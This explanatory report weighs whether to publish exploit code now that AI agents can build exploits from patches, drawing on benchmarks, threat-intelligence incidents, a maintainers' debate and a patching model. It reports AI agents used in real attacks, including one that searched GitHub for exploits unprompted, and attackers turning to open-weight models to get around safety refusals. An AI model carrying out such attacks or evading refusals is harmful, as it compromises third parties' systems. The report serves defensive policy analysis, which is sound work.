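Much of this spread comes from different definitions of success. For the same Windows flaws, producing a full exploit cost more than ten times as much as causing a crash.

It also matters whether a cost figure includes failures. In *ExploitGym*, GPT-5.5 spent an average of $23 on each task it solved, but about $260 per success counting failures. Anyday's median of about $25 is much less impressive if it covers only successful runs. CVE-GENIE's $2.77 is an average per CVE, and if that includes failed ones, each success cost about $5.40.

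These figures cover only the use of the models, not the researchers' time or the work of building harnesses and test machines. A real attacker would also have to do or copy that work.

Whether such costs deter an attacker depends on how many victims they expect. An exploit that costs $2,000 adds $2 per victim if it works on 1,000 machines. The same $2,000 is a serious expense for someone who wants to break into one small company's server, and for a beginner who doesn't know whether the attempt will work. Public code also lets many attackers use one person's work. If 100 attackers each had to rebuild the same $2,000 exploit, they would spend $200,000 in total.

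### Who still gains from public code

Ready-to-run exploits help attackers with weak or cheap models the most. With a library of them, TermiAgent compromised 60% of its test servers using a model small enough to run on a laptop. The targets in *ExploitGym* were harder, but GLM-5.1's four successes there suggest that some models can do little when they have to write a difficult exploit themselves.

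Rougher PoCs mainly help attackers whose models can finish them, as in the tests by Jang and colleagues. A model as capable as Mythos Preview may need PoCs for fewer flaws. The group that gains most from rough PoCs will therefore change as models improve.

Public code also helps attackers whom the stronger models refuse, because a model's safety filters can't stop them from downloading a finished exploit from a public website. In the *ExploitGym* tests, OpenAI's standard filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5 once they were turned back on, 88% of them before the agent had used any tools. Those attempts used the benchmark's ordinary prompts, so the filters might do worse against someone trying to evade them. Refusal rates also differ greatly between models. In early tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of requests for exploits, while GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 refused fewer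 than 10% of somewhat different requests.

Those attackers can also use open-weight models, as Madhavapeddy did. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the published evidence and found that, within months, open-weight models could find flaws and prove them real as independently as earlier leading systems. They may not write full exploits as well as Mythos Preview, but refusals will protect less as open-weight models improve.

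For attackers short of time, the value of a public exploit depends on the flaw. It saves almost no time if an agent can write one in a minute, as with cohttp. It can save up to half a day on the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview managed to exploit, and possibly much more on those it didn't. But a public exploit only saves time if it appears before an agent could write one. React2Shell's took about 30 hours to appear, and an agent that needed 12 hours would have finished well before then.

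If agents had already made public code unnecessary for most attackers, attacks would probably start sooner after disclosure. Lbath and colleagues examined a decade of public records and found that the number of disclosed vulnerabilities more than doubled in 2026, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed. Perhaps few attackers were using agents to write exploits, or writing the exploit was not what had been slowing them down. Xiao and colleagues point out that attackers also need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

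The records may also be too early to show an effect. Most attackers had no access to Mythos Preview in the first half of 2026. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that equally capable models would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, between November 2026 and May 2027. If they are right, attack records from 2027 will be a much better test of whether attackers still need other people's code.

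## What have attackers been seen doing with public exploits and AI?

Attackers have adapted public exploits within a day and used AI to write exploits from patches. Investigators have rarely documented both in the same attack. In the best-documented case of an AI agent downloading public exploits by itself, the agent didn't compromise anything. In most other cases, public reports omit either where the exploit came from or whether AI helped write it.

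| Case | Public exploit | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks on React2Shell by China-linked groups, December 2025 | Probably not used | None reported |
| Belarus-linked attack on a Ukrainian government body, April 2026 | Used, with changes | None reported |
| Attacks by an Iran-linked group | Used, with changes | None reported |
| Attacks on cPanel servers, 2026 | Used, after a small change to a detection tool | None reported |
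| exploit_agent, a tool that works from patches, 2026 | None reported | Used |
| Mass attack on PaperCut print servers, 2026 | Unknown | Probably used |
| Intrusions with the ARTEX, CAIRN and PentAGI frameworks, 2026 | None reported | Used |
| Attacks by a lone operator in Zhuhai, China, 2026 | Used | Used |

Attacks with no reported AI use may still have involved it. Investigators can often recognise a public exploit from the traces it leaves on a victim's machine, but attackers run their language models elsewhere, where the victim's security software can't detect them. Investigators learned about exploit_agent and the Zhuhai operator because both had left their servers open to the internet. More careful attackers could be combining AI with public exploits without anyone knowing.

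### React2Shell

In the React2Shell case, two China-linked groups, which CrowdStrike calls Vault Panda and Genesis Panda, were attacking within 24 hours of the patch, before the first known working PoC was public. They most likely built their own exploits from the patch, so the case probably doesn't show how fast attackers pick up public exploits. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) mentions it straight after its statistics on that speed, as an even faster case.

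According to Infosecurity Magazine, the two groups installed remote-control software and stole credentials. CrowdStrike's researchers say the groups move fast because they watch for new disclosures, quickly check which flaws they can exploit, and keep their other tools ready.

These first attacks would almost certainly have happened without the public code. The later attacks are harder to judge. CrowdStrike investigated more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days, and a working exploit was public for most of that time, but the company doesn't break the victims down by date or by the exploit used. Rapid7's decoy servers recorded attacks that copied the public PoC's technique, so some attackers were using it, but some of them might have written their own exploit within a few days without it.

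Holding back the public code would probably have made little difference, however, to the AI-assisted React2Keys operation, which CloudSEK described almost a year later. Metasploit had included a ready-to-run exploit all that time, but that was also plenty of time for an attacker with AI to write one.

### Public exploits that attackers adapted

On 29 April 2026, a researcher published technical details and a proof-of-concept exploit for a Linux flaw disclosed that day. Just over 20 hours later, CrowdStrike detected activity by a Belarus-linked group it calls UMBRAL BISON. The group had modified the public exploit and used it against a Ukrainian government entity, Lagonsin reports.

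This is better evidence that publication matters than any comparison of dates, because the group used a version of the published code. But the flaw only lets someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more control over it, so the group must have found another way in first. Without the public exploit, it would probably still have been inside the Ukrainian system but might not have gained full control that day. A skilled group could have written its own exploit from the technical details, but nobody has published an estimate of how long that would have taken.

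Lagonsin also describes an Iran-linked group, STATIC KITTEN, that used a modified public exploit with 13 payloads for tasks such as surveying targets, creating accounts and keeping access. He doesn't name the flaw, give a date or explain who wrote the payloads. If the group wrote all 13, it could probably have written the exploit too, and the public code mainly saved it time. The group may have depended on the public code much more if the payloads came with the exploit.

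Somebody released a program to help people detect a cPanel vulnerability. Attackers turned it into an exploit with a minor change to the code, then used it in widespread attacks.

Lagonsin doesn't identify the vulnerability, but it was probably the cPanel flaw that attackers were already exploiting before the April 2026 patch. If so, some attacks would have happened without the detection tool. It is unclear how much the tool contributed to the sudden jump in attacks a few days after the patch.

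*CVE-2026-41940 (cPanel/WHM SessionScribe)* (2026) is a set of field notes from rfxn, which publishes free tools for checking and protecting cPanel servers. In every confirmed compromise that rfxn examined, the attack followed the same sequence until the last, destructive stage, and rfxn concludes that attackers were sharing one toolkit. The attacks would probably have varied more if each attacker had worked out the exploit independently, so shared code very likely made this wave larger. But the toolkit could have come from the people who were exploiting the flaw before disclosure, and nothing published ties it to the detection tool.

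### AI that works from patches

In November 2026 Google reported the first known case of attackers using an AI system to turn patches into exploits without human involvement. Two months earlier, it had not seen any fully autonomous attack system used against real targets. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a broader shift from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together. Its main example is exploit_agent, and Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026) describes the tool in more detail. It uses several language models to compare popular web applications before and after each patch. When it finds a likely flaw, it drafts an exploit and runs it automatically.

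exploit_agent therefore draws on patches, and Riley doesn't mention any public exploits. Withholding exploit code wouldn't have stopped its operator, who seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It is the closest real-world equivalent of the experiments in which models rebuilt exploits from fixes.

It is unclear how well the tool worked. Investigators found victims' data on the same server, but some or all of it could have been obtained with other scripts they found, which were for guessing passwords and installing hidden access on websites. Riley does not say how many sites exploit_agent broke into with exploits it wrote itself.

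Google's analysts think attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on patched flaws than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch gives the model limited material to study. The case of two flaws in PaperCut's print-management software fits that view. Attackers exploited them as zero-days in late August 2026. After disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day.

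Four days after disclosure, GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organisations. According to Riley, the attackers probably used language models to build their exploits. In one case they gained control of a victim's whole Windows network within minutes of getting in.

If Huntress could produce an exploit in a day, attackers with similar models could have produced one in four days. In that case, holding back public exploits would have delayed this campaign by a few days at most. But Riley doesn't report whether anyone had published a PaperCut exploit by the fourth day, so the attackers may have had one to copy or give to their models.

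The role of public code is clearer in an earlier case. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by discovering the exploit. Because the flaw was a zero-day, the attacker had no patch to study and presumably no published exploit to work from.

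### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

ARTEX is an open-source framework in which several AI agents carry out a penetration test. *Test d'intrusion* (Marchive, 2026) dates its public release to July 2026. *La vague de l'AI agentique offensive s'étend* (Marchive, 2026) reports that attackers in Asia were using ARTEX and similar frameworks by September, and that the attacks have since spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, gives advice on defending against them. ARTEX was reportedly involved in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

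Google's November report describes attacks using two more frameworks. One attacker used CAIRN during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another ran a customised version of PentAGI from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities. Riley says attackers use such frameworks to automate individual steps of an intrusion that people still direct.

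Riley doesn't report whether CAIRN or PentAGI used public exploits, patches or both in these attacks. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* gives a little more detail about another campaign, in which agents looked up techniques in public vulnerability databases and on GitHub as they went, instead of carrying a fixed set of exploits. But the campaign didn't rely on any single CVE. The agents took advantage of incorrect settings, exposed administration pages and weak passwords, so they might have done almost as well without any exploit code.

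The frameworks are also published attack tools. The wave of attacks started about two months after ARTEX's release, which suggests that the release contributed. But cheap models were improving over the same months, and attackers had other frameworks to choose from. Without ARTEX, they might have used one of those, perhaps a little later or less effectively.

### An agent that downloaded its own exploits

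The clearest case of an attacker using AI with public exploits comes from Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker in Zhuhai who ran an agent on a DeepSeek model and instructed it through the messaging app Telegram. The agent accidentally made the attacker's files public, including logs of its own work, which gave investigators a rare step-by-step record of what it had done.

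In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers online, but the exploit failed because it needed settings that the vulnerable target didn't have. Without being told to, the agent then searched GitHub for other recent exploits and chose one for n8n, a popular automation program. It checked roughly 40 n8n addresses and found three running vulnerable versions, but the exploit failed on those too because of how their owners had set them up. The surviving log ends after the agent scanned more than 50 other servers and found none that met the exploit's requirements.

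The attacker had more success in separate operations that Unit 42 classes as manual, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in Citrix network equipment and running commands on 11 servers through a flaw in marimo, the Python tool.

The agent compromised nothing, so its known results would have been the same without public exploits. The effect on the manual attacks is less clear. Unit 42 thinks the attacker probably got the exploit tools from public repositories, either directly or through the agent, but the attacker also wrote custom scanning scripts and may have been able to write exploits. One download, a supposed exploit for Palo Alto's own firewalls, contained placeholder values and couldn't have worked, and the attacker never ran it.

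The agent searched widely but found no server on which its exploits would work. Unit 42 argues that the agent failed by a narrow margin and would have succeeded against servers with weaker settings. That is true of any single target, but it understates how hard it is for attackers to find a vulnerable one. Success rates from the laboratory experiments, where every target was vulnerable, don't carry over to servers picked from the internet.

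One failed session doesn't show that agents can't do this. The agent surveyed thousands of possible targets in minutes and moved on to a new flaw when the first one failed. The attack could have succeeded with a more capable model or a flaw that works on default settings. The attacker had also tried Western models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards refused requests and that it disabled an account it linked to the campaign.

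### Britain's assessment

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed AI-assisted attacks in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in them since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The NCSC named ARTEX as the framework getting the most attention and listed five others, including CAIRN and PentAGI. Attackers were combining such frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

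The NCSC also stated that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker nothing they didn't already have. In the same post, it credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability", but the improvement it described is in speed, thoroughness and cost. An agent can search an entire network without getting tired and can learn immediately from a failed attempt. The agents are also noisy, which makes them easier to detect, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

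How much public exploit code helps the agents depends on which familiar weaknesses they are exploiting. The NCSC's examples include forgotten access keys and unprotected interfaces between programs. An attacker can use those without any exploit, so withholding exploit code would not prevent such attacks. Old, unpatched software is also a familiar weakness, and a public exploit could help an attacker a lot against it. Martin doesn't report how the attacks divide between these two kinds of weakness, or how large the rise is.

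Three weeks earlier, officials had said that AI was uncovering far more vulnerabilities but that experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This and the later statement could both be true, because if attackers switch to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, AI-assisted attacks increase while the total hardly changes. A week after the November post, progress in frontier models prompted the NCSC to publish a more urgent warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

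### Faster attackers or more attackers?

CrowdStrike says that rapid exploitation predates frontier AI, though it expects AI to make attacks faster still. Its four cases support the first claim, because the speed of each can be explained without AI. React2Shell's early attackers were well-prepared groups, and a skilled programmer can make small changes to a public exploit in a few hours without AI.

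Others argue that AI is enabling more people to carry out attacks. Fast attacks by state-linked groups are not evidence against that, because experts could have been fast all along while novices are only now able to take part. Google's September report provides some support for the argument. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, one financially motivated attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. Google's analysts associate that scale and speed with larger and better-funded groups.

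However, that attacker had already broken into an organisation's cloud systems to run the agents. The Zhuhai attacker is a self-described security researcher whose attacks succeeded only when done by hand. Whoever built exploit_agent could connect several models into a working system. All three had some skill before AI helped them. These cases are therefore good evidence that AI lets one capable person attack many more targets, but weak evidence that it has enabled unskilled people to attack successfully.

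Some novices may well be succeeding with ARTEX, which anyone can download. The rise in attacks reported by the NCSC could include many attacks by novices, but it could equally come from experienced criminals trying a new tool. Investigators can't tell which from the number of attacks alone. They would need to know who the attackers were and what they had been able to do before.

Researchers also disagree about whether AI has changed the overall speed of exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Lbath and colleagues also saw disclosures rise, but attacks didn't follow them noticeably sooner. The evidence for faster discovery is stronger because both analyses and the British officials agree on it.

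## What are the arguments for and against publishing?

The case for publishing exploit code is strongest when attackers would soon have working code anyway and defenders use the published version to patch or block attacks sooner. It is weakest when withholding the code would keep it from most attackers for weeks while people install the fix. Much of the dispute is about which situation is more common, and nobody has good data on that.

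### Testing fixes and detecting attacks

Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, defends publication in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. He argues that defenders can't test their protections against an attack unless they know how it works. He thinks AI has strengthened this argument, because a security company can now give new proof-of-concept code to a language model and get detection rules within seconds.

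Some companies already build their defences this way. VulnCheck's staff write exploits, run them on vulnerable systems they have set up, create detection rules from the results and then try to evade those rules.

A PoC also shows whether a fix removed the flaw. A security researcher at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) defended PoCs on these grounds in 2019, and JKU's *Vulnerability Finding and PoCs* extends the argument to AI. AI tools report more suspected flaws than people can check by hand. If each report comes with a PoC, a computer can run the PoCs and discard the reports whose PoCs do nothing.

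This is a good argument for writing PoCs but a weaker one for publishing them, because a maintainer can run a PoC that was sent privately. The many organisations that only use the software need a public PoC if they want to check their own servers.

A mass release in June 2026 shows how defenders can use public exploits. A researcher who goes by "bikini" posted more than 30 exploits for zero-days in open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the VLC video player, without telling the maintainers. *Researcher Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that detection engineer Ethan Andrews wrote and publicly shared 44 detection rules in response. Andrews also said that attackers were exploiting the most serious of the flaws, in libssh2. The library's maintainers had a fix in their development code but hadn't yet released a version that included it.

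The 44 rules help against any flaws that attackers already knew about. For flaws that were new to them, the rules only undo part of the damage from the release. A private report would have given the maintainers a chance to fix those flaws first.

bikini told Poireault that the aim was to draw people into the field. Current flaws are more interesting to learners, bikini argued, and nobody has to install outdated software to practise on them. But collections such as Vulhub already save learners most of the installation work, and their users can practise without putting anyone else at risk.

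Public code can also mislead the people who write detection rules. GreyNoise's *The PoC Pollution Problem* (2025) describes engineers spending hours on AI-written PoCs that never worked. If a fake PoC sends malformed requests that no real attacker would send, a rule based on it can raise false alarms and miss the actual attack. A language model may write a rule in seconds, as McKee says, but somebody still has to check that the exploit is real.

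Data from Kenna Security suggests that some attacks had been going on unnoticed until a detection rule revealed them. For 17% of the exploited CVEs, the first recorded attack came on the day a rule went live. Kenna gave more weight to the fact that only a tiny share of all attack activity fell on that day. But a rule keeps working after its first day, so that share is little help in estimating how many attacks an earlier rule would have stopped.

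### Do attackers need the published code?

McKee also argues that capable attackers will write their own exploit for any flaw worth the effort. If researchers keep theirs secret, only the attackers know how the attack works, which he says is effectively a zero-day for defenders. He considers this far more dangerous than less skilled attackers copying public code.

There is good evidence that some attackers don't need public exploit code. Groups linked to China attacked React servers before a working proof of concept was public, and Google found attackers using an AI tool that turns patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*).

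The comparison with a zero-day is much weaker. When a researcher withholds an exploit for a patched flaw, defenders still have the patch and can install it without seeing an attack. They lose a way of testing their systems and detection rules, but the researcher could give the code privately to the companies that write the rules. McKee also offers no figures showing that secret exploits do more harm than copied ones. In his own opening example, attackers used a public React2Shell PoC to target more than 50 organisations within hours.

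Anyday Security makes a more specific version of the argument that secrecy keeps defenders uninformed. Many security teams treat "no public PoC" as a sign that a flaw can wait, and use it to decide what to test and which detection rules to write. If an AI model can build an exploit from the patch for about $25, the lack of a public one doesn't make it safe to wait. Publishing the exploit would correct this mistake, but so would persuading teams to stop relying on that sign.

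### Code that arrives before the update

The main argument against early publication is that attackers can use new code immediately, while most organisations take weeks or months to install a fix. Cyentia Institute's *Patching, Fast and Slow* puts the time to close half of all vulnerabilities at about a month. If an exploit comes out on the same day as the patch, nearly every system is therefore still unpatched.

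Patching is slow even for flaws that attackers are known to be using. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion patching records from the security company Qualys. In 2025, 35% of vulnerable installations were still unpatched 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% stayed unpatched with no sign of being fixed. Organisations closed more vulnerabilities than in any earlier year, but the number they had to close grew faster.

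People who favour immediate release often point out that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. Kenna replies that attacks usually spread gradually over many months, so most potential victims are still unharmed when someone detects the first attack. This reply is strong when the early attackers are few and keep their exploit to themselves.

Delaying publication of exploit code by a month helps organisations that patch during that month, but it doesn't protect the 9% of installations that stay vulnerable indefinitely.

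Less skilled attackers probably gain the most from early publication. McKee concedes that they can run code they don't understand and that this makes attacks more likely. Agents running on cheap models may belong in the same group, since TermiAgent compromised 60% of its test servers using a library of exploits and a model small enough to run on a laptop. Such attackers may soon have agents that write exploits for them, as supporters of publishing usually reply, but that is a weak reason to give them exploits before then.

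### The maintainers' debate

In April 2026 a long argument about secrecy began on oss-security, a public mailing list for people who handle flaws in open-source software. It was mostly about embargoes and only occasionally about exploit code, but both disputes depend on how soon someone else will find what a researcher is keeping secret.

Stanley (2026) started the thread with *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, which were receiving a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. He was tempted to assume that anyone with the same tools could find the same flaws, and to stop keeping those flaws secret.

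Several people agreed. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, had seen independent groups report the same flaw while it was under embargo. Tarreau (2026), a Linux kernel developer, wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed while maintainers wait. He had begun releasing fixes quickly and omitting unnecessary details from their public descriptions.

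Yves-Alexis Perez, in a reply quoted by Greg KH (2026), complained that quiet fixes also hide security changes from the people who include a project's code in their own products. Those people can't study every change, and they miss some important ones. An attacker may well study the changes more patiently. In one case jefftk describes, somebody noticed a quiet Linux patch and announced what it was for.

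Dahlman (2026), who was unsure whether to release a PoC, objected that not all AI discoveries are equally easy to repeat. Anyone could probably find a flaw that a small model finds on a home computer, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars in computing to find may stay secret for a while. He also thought AI was speeding up the discovery of flaws more than it was speeding up fixes. Dropping embargoes would interrupt maintainers more often without giving them more time.

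Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, said that perhaps a third of Samba's valid security bugs had been reported more than once. That makes rediscovery common, but it doesn't support treating every AI-found flaw as public, since about two thirds had only one report. The true rate could be higher, because attackers who find a flaw don't report it.

Bagnall also gave a reason to keep coordinating fixes. Language models make it easier to build an exploit from a patch, so it matters more that everyone can patch at the same time, at least for defending against opportunistic attackers with little skill.

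Keeping reports of flaws private takes work, much of it unpaid. In a second message, Stanley explained that handling many reports in private was causing accidental leaks, and that publishing them would let more people help write fixes. Colleagues had also given him reasons to keep embargoes, such as the time and money it takes to find a flaw using a language model. He decided to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary.

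Public release can also add to the work. The company ROI AI (2026) argued that publishing puts maintainers under time pressure and helps attackers. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that the work of keeping a secret can delay the patch, and that a single malicious person with the same tool makes the secrecy pointless. Each could be right about different projects. Time pressure is a serious burden for one volunteer with no fix ready, while a large project may gain more from the extra help.

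Madhavapeddy describes the same shortage from his own experience. AI has made exploits easy to write, but a fix that doesn't break anything else still takes careful work, and maintainers of OCaml software can't push updates directly to users as Google does with Chrome. If an exploit comes out before one of these projects has a fix, the maintainer has to put aside all other work, and users can do little except switch the program off.

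### Who has something to sell

Rapid7, McKee's employer, develops Metasploit and sells security products that benefit from a steady supply of exploits. Anyday says the lack of a public PoC no longer means anything, and offers its own working PoCs to verified defenders.

Critics of early publication have commercial interests too. Kenna Security, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study that found early exploits harmful. ROI AI wrote to the mailing list from a sales address and recommended AI for filtering security reports, which Bachmeyer dismissed as marketing.

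These interests matter most where a claim has no data behind it, such as McKee's judgement that secret exploits are the greater danger. Readers can allow for Kenna's interest more easily, because Kenna published enough detail for them to see where its conclusion goes beyond its evidence.

### A calculation with assumed numbers

A simple calculation shows why the two sides can agree on how attacks work and still reach opposite conclusions about publishing. All its numbers are assumptions.

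Suppose that 10,000 vulnerable systems are exposed to the internet on the day a patch comes out. Without attacks, half of them would get the patch in the first 30 days, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. This half-life corresponds to a daily patching rate, $\lambda$, of about 2.3%:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{30} \approx 0.0231$$

Attackers compromise each unpatched system with a daily probability $a$. This is 0.1% if no exploit code is in circulation and 0.5% if it is. Each system is then in a race between its owner and the attackers, and the attackers win a share of the races equal to their share of the combined rate:

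$$\text{eventual compromises} = 10{,}000 \times \frac{a}{a+\lambda}$$

With no code in circulation, this gives 415 compromises. With code public from day 0, it gives 1,779. If the code starts to circulate on day $T$, the total is:

$$C(T) \approx 415 + 1{,}364 \times e^{-0.0241\,T}$$

The exponential term is the share of systems still unpatched and uncompromised on day $T$, which are the ones the new code puts at greater risk.

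| What happens | Patching half-life | Eventual compromises |
|---|---|---|
| No exploit code ever circulates | 30 days | 415 |
| The researcher publishes on day 30, and attackers have no code before then | 30 days | 1,077 |
| The researcher withholds the code, but attackers' agents produce it by day 1 | 30 days | 1,747 |
| The researcher publishes on day 0 | 30 days | 1,779 |
| The researcher publishes on day 0, and organisations patch faster as a result | 20 days | 1,261 |

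If nobody else would ever have produced the code, publishing on day 0 causes 1,364 extra compromises. If attackers' agents would have produced it by day 1, publishing causes only 32. If publishing also cuts the half-life to 20 days, it prevents 486 compromises (1,747 minus 1,261).

Publishing exploit code can be harmful or helpful overall because its harm and its possible benefit depend on different things. It gives attackers the code earlier, which does almost no harm if they would have had it the next day. It may also lead to faster patching, which protects systems for as long as they would otherwise have stayed vulnerable.

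If no other code would have circulated, publishing raises the total from 415 to 1,261, even with the shorter patching half-life. Because publishing makes attacks five times as likely, patching would have to be five times as fast to break even, which means a half-life of six days. With a half-life of 20 days, publishing on day 0 lowers the total only if attackers would otherwise have had the code within about 20 days.

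If withholding gains only one day, however, almost any benefit from publishing would outweigh that gain. Publishing would only have to shorten the half-life from 30 days to about 29.3.

Some release rules already follow this logic. The private mailing lists on which Linux distributors share news of flaws encourage people to publish any exploits 1 to 30 days after the flaw becomes public. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* suggests matching the delay to the time someone else would take to develop the exploit. In the calculation, publishing at that point adds no compromises because attackers already have the code. In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023) explains that the lists' administrator chose the 1-to-30-day range in 2023. Since then, agents have made it realistic to develop exploits for many more flaws in a time near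 the shorter end of that range.

### Where the calculation is too simple

The day-1 case assumes that exploits built by attackers' agents spread as widely as public ones, but they may not. One criminal's private exploit can't help thousands of others, and many attackers may have no agent good enough to write one. If agent-built exploits raise the daily chance of compromise to only 0.3%, withholding again leads to fewer compromises (1,132) than publishing with faster patching (1,261). The argument for publishing therefore requires that most of the attackers who matter, not just some, can rebuild an exploit within a day.

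Real patching also doesn't proceed at a constant rate. Abbasi's figure of 35% unpatched at day 28 corresponds to a half-life of about 18 days. At that pace nearly every system would have the patch within six months, but about 9% of installations stay open. If 900 of the 10,000 systems never get the patch, the total over one year is about 653 compromises without exploit code and 2,374 with it, so the gap grows from 1,364 to 1,721.

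Patching speed also affects how much a delay can achieve. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life* estimates that an average organisation needs about five months to fix half of its vulnerabilities, compared with one month in the Cyentia Institute's figures. Software that updates itself can be patched much faster. Bagnall notes that some programs on his colleagues' workstations update automatically, while planning upgrades for a large cloud system seems to be a full-time job.

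Here are the results for three half-lives, if attackers have no other source of code and publication doesn't affect patching:

| Patching half-life | Compromises if published on day 0 | If published on day 30 | Share prevented by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 212 | 43 | 80% |
| 30 days | 1,779 | 1,077 | 39% |
| 150 days | 5,197 | 4,667 | 10% |

Waiting a month to publish exploit code works well for a browser that updates itself, but it does little for equipment that people take most of a year to patch, because most of those systems are still vulnerable when the code comes out. One waiting period for every kind of software is therefore hard to justify.

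### What would settle it

The most important unknown is how much public code changes the daily chance of compromise. Kenna found that exploited flaws with public code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without, but that figure includes failed attempts and may reflect other differences between the flaws. A randomised trial comparing immediate with delayed release could measure the change if it counted compromised machines.

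Researchers would also need to know how soon attackers get working code when nobody publishes any, and how many of them get it. Duplicate reports like Samba's show how often honest researchers find the same flaw, which is only indirect evidence about attackers. Decoy servers could provide better evidence by recording the first successful attack on each newly patched flaw that has no public exploit, and how many separate attackers follow.

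Some data on exploits and patching already exists, and it doesn't help the case for publishing. Tenable's *What Is the Lifespan of a Vulnerability?* found that 76% of flaws with exploits were still unpatched after 30 days, compared with 73% of those without. In Kenna's data, the half-life was 112 days when the exploit came out before the patch and 97 days when it came out after. Both comparisons are several years old, and neither shows what would have happened to the same flaws without publication, but they don't support the idea that publication cuts the half-life by a third.

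Detection may be a better argument for publishing. If attackers would have the code by day 1 anyway, and publication doesn't speed up patching, detection rules based on the published exploit would need to stop only about 2% of otherwise successful attacks for publishing to break even. If nobody else would ever have the code, the rules would need to stop 80%.

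## How can exploit collections be released, and who sets the rules?

A team that holds a collection of working exploits can publish everything or keep everything secret. It can also publish only the vulnerable targets, share the exploits with people it has vetted, wait until users have had time to patch, or release detection rules instead. AI companies can also restrict the models that write exploits. There is some evidence that deadlines lead software vendors to fix flaws faster, but very little that any of these options reduces attacks. Laws and platform rules mostly leave the decision to whoever holds the code, with China as the main exception.

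### What research teams have released

Six recent projects on AI and exploits made quite different choices about release. Mai and colleagues built TermiAgent, and *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* describes CVE-GENIE. *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino, 2025) presents a similar system from Purdue University, which reproduced 71 of 102 CVEs. The other three are benchmarks: *ExploitGym*, its predecessor *CyberGym* (2025), and *CVE-Bench* (2025), which covers 40 critical flaws in web applications.

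| Project | Published | Held back | Which flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-GENIE | The system, exploits, tests and logs | Nothing reported | Those with a public patch |
| Purdue system | The system, exploits and test set-ups | Nothing reported | Publicly disclosed CVEs |
| CyberGym | Code and data | Inputs that trigger newly found flaws, until a patch or 90 days | Patched at least three months earlier |
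| ExploitGym | Vulnerable programs and inputs that trigger the flaws | Solutions, and anything newly found until a patch or 90 days | Patched before inclusion |
| CVE-Bench | Vulnerable web applications and scoring code | Nearly all the reference exploits | Publicly disclosed CVEs |
| TermiAgent | 510 vulnerable servers | The agent and its packaged exploits | Publicly disclosed CVEs |

The CVE-GENIE team released the most, publishing exploits for the 428 CVEs it reproduced, the system itself, and full logs of the agents' work. The team accepts that attackers could use the system, but wants to help defenders, who need realistic flaws to test their detection and patching tools on.

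The CVE-GENIE paper justifies the decision with the Menlo Report, a set of ethical guidelines for computer research that the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. The report's principle of beneficence is that researchers should maximise the likely benefits of their work and minimise the likely harms. The CVE-GENIE team says it strongly believes that the benefits outweigh the harms, but it does not estimate either.

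A proper assessment would have considered the exploits, the system and the logs separately, because their risks differ. The exploits work only on known flaws, which become less useful to attackers as people patch them. The system can be used on a flaw announced the same day. The logs are meant to help people train better open models for reproducing CVEs, and if that works, attackers will get those models too, with no company monitoring their use.

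ReversingLabs, a security company, says CVE-GENIE is as useful to attackers as to defenders. That probably overstates its value to attackers, because they don't need the part that installs vulnerable software, but they could still use the rest.

Lotfi and colleagues defend their work by saying that every flaw was already public and that they ran all their tests in isolated containers. This shows that the experiments were safe, but it doesn't cover what other people might do with the exploits.

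Full release gives everyone access and leaves nothing to leak, but the team can't undo it. Neither team reports any evidence on whether attackers have used its code.

### Is it enough that a flaw has a patch?

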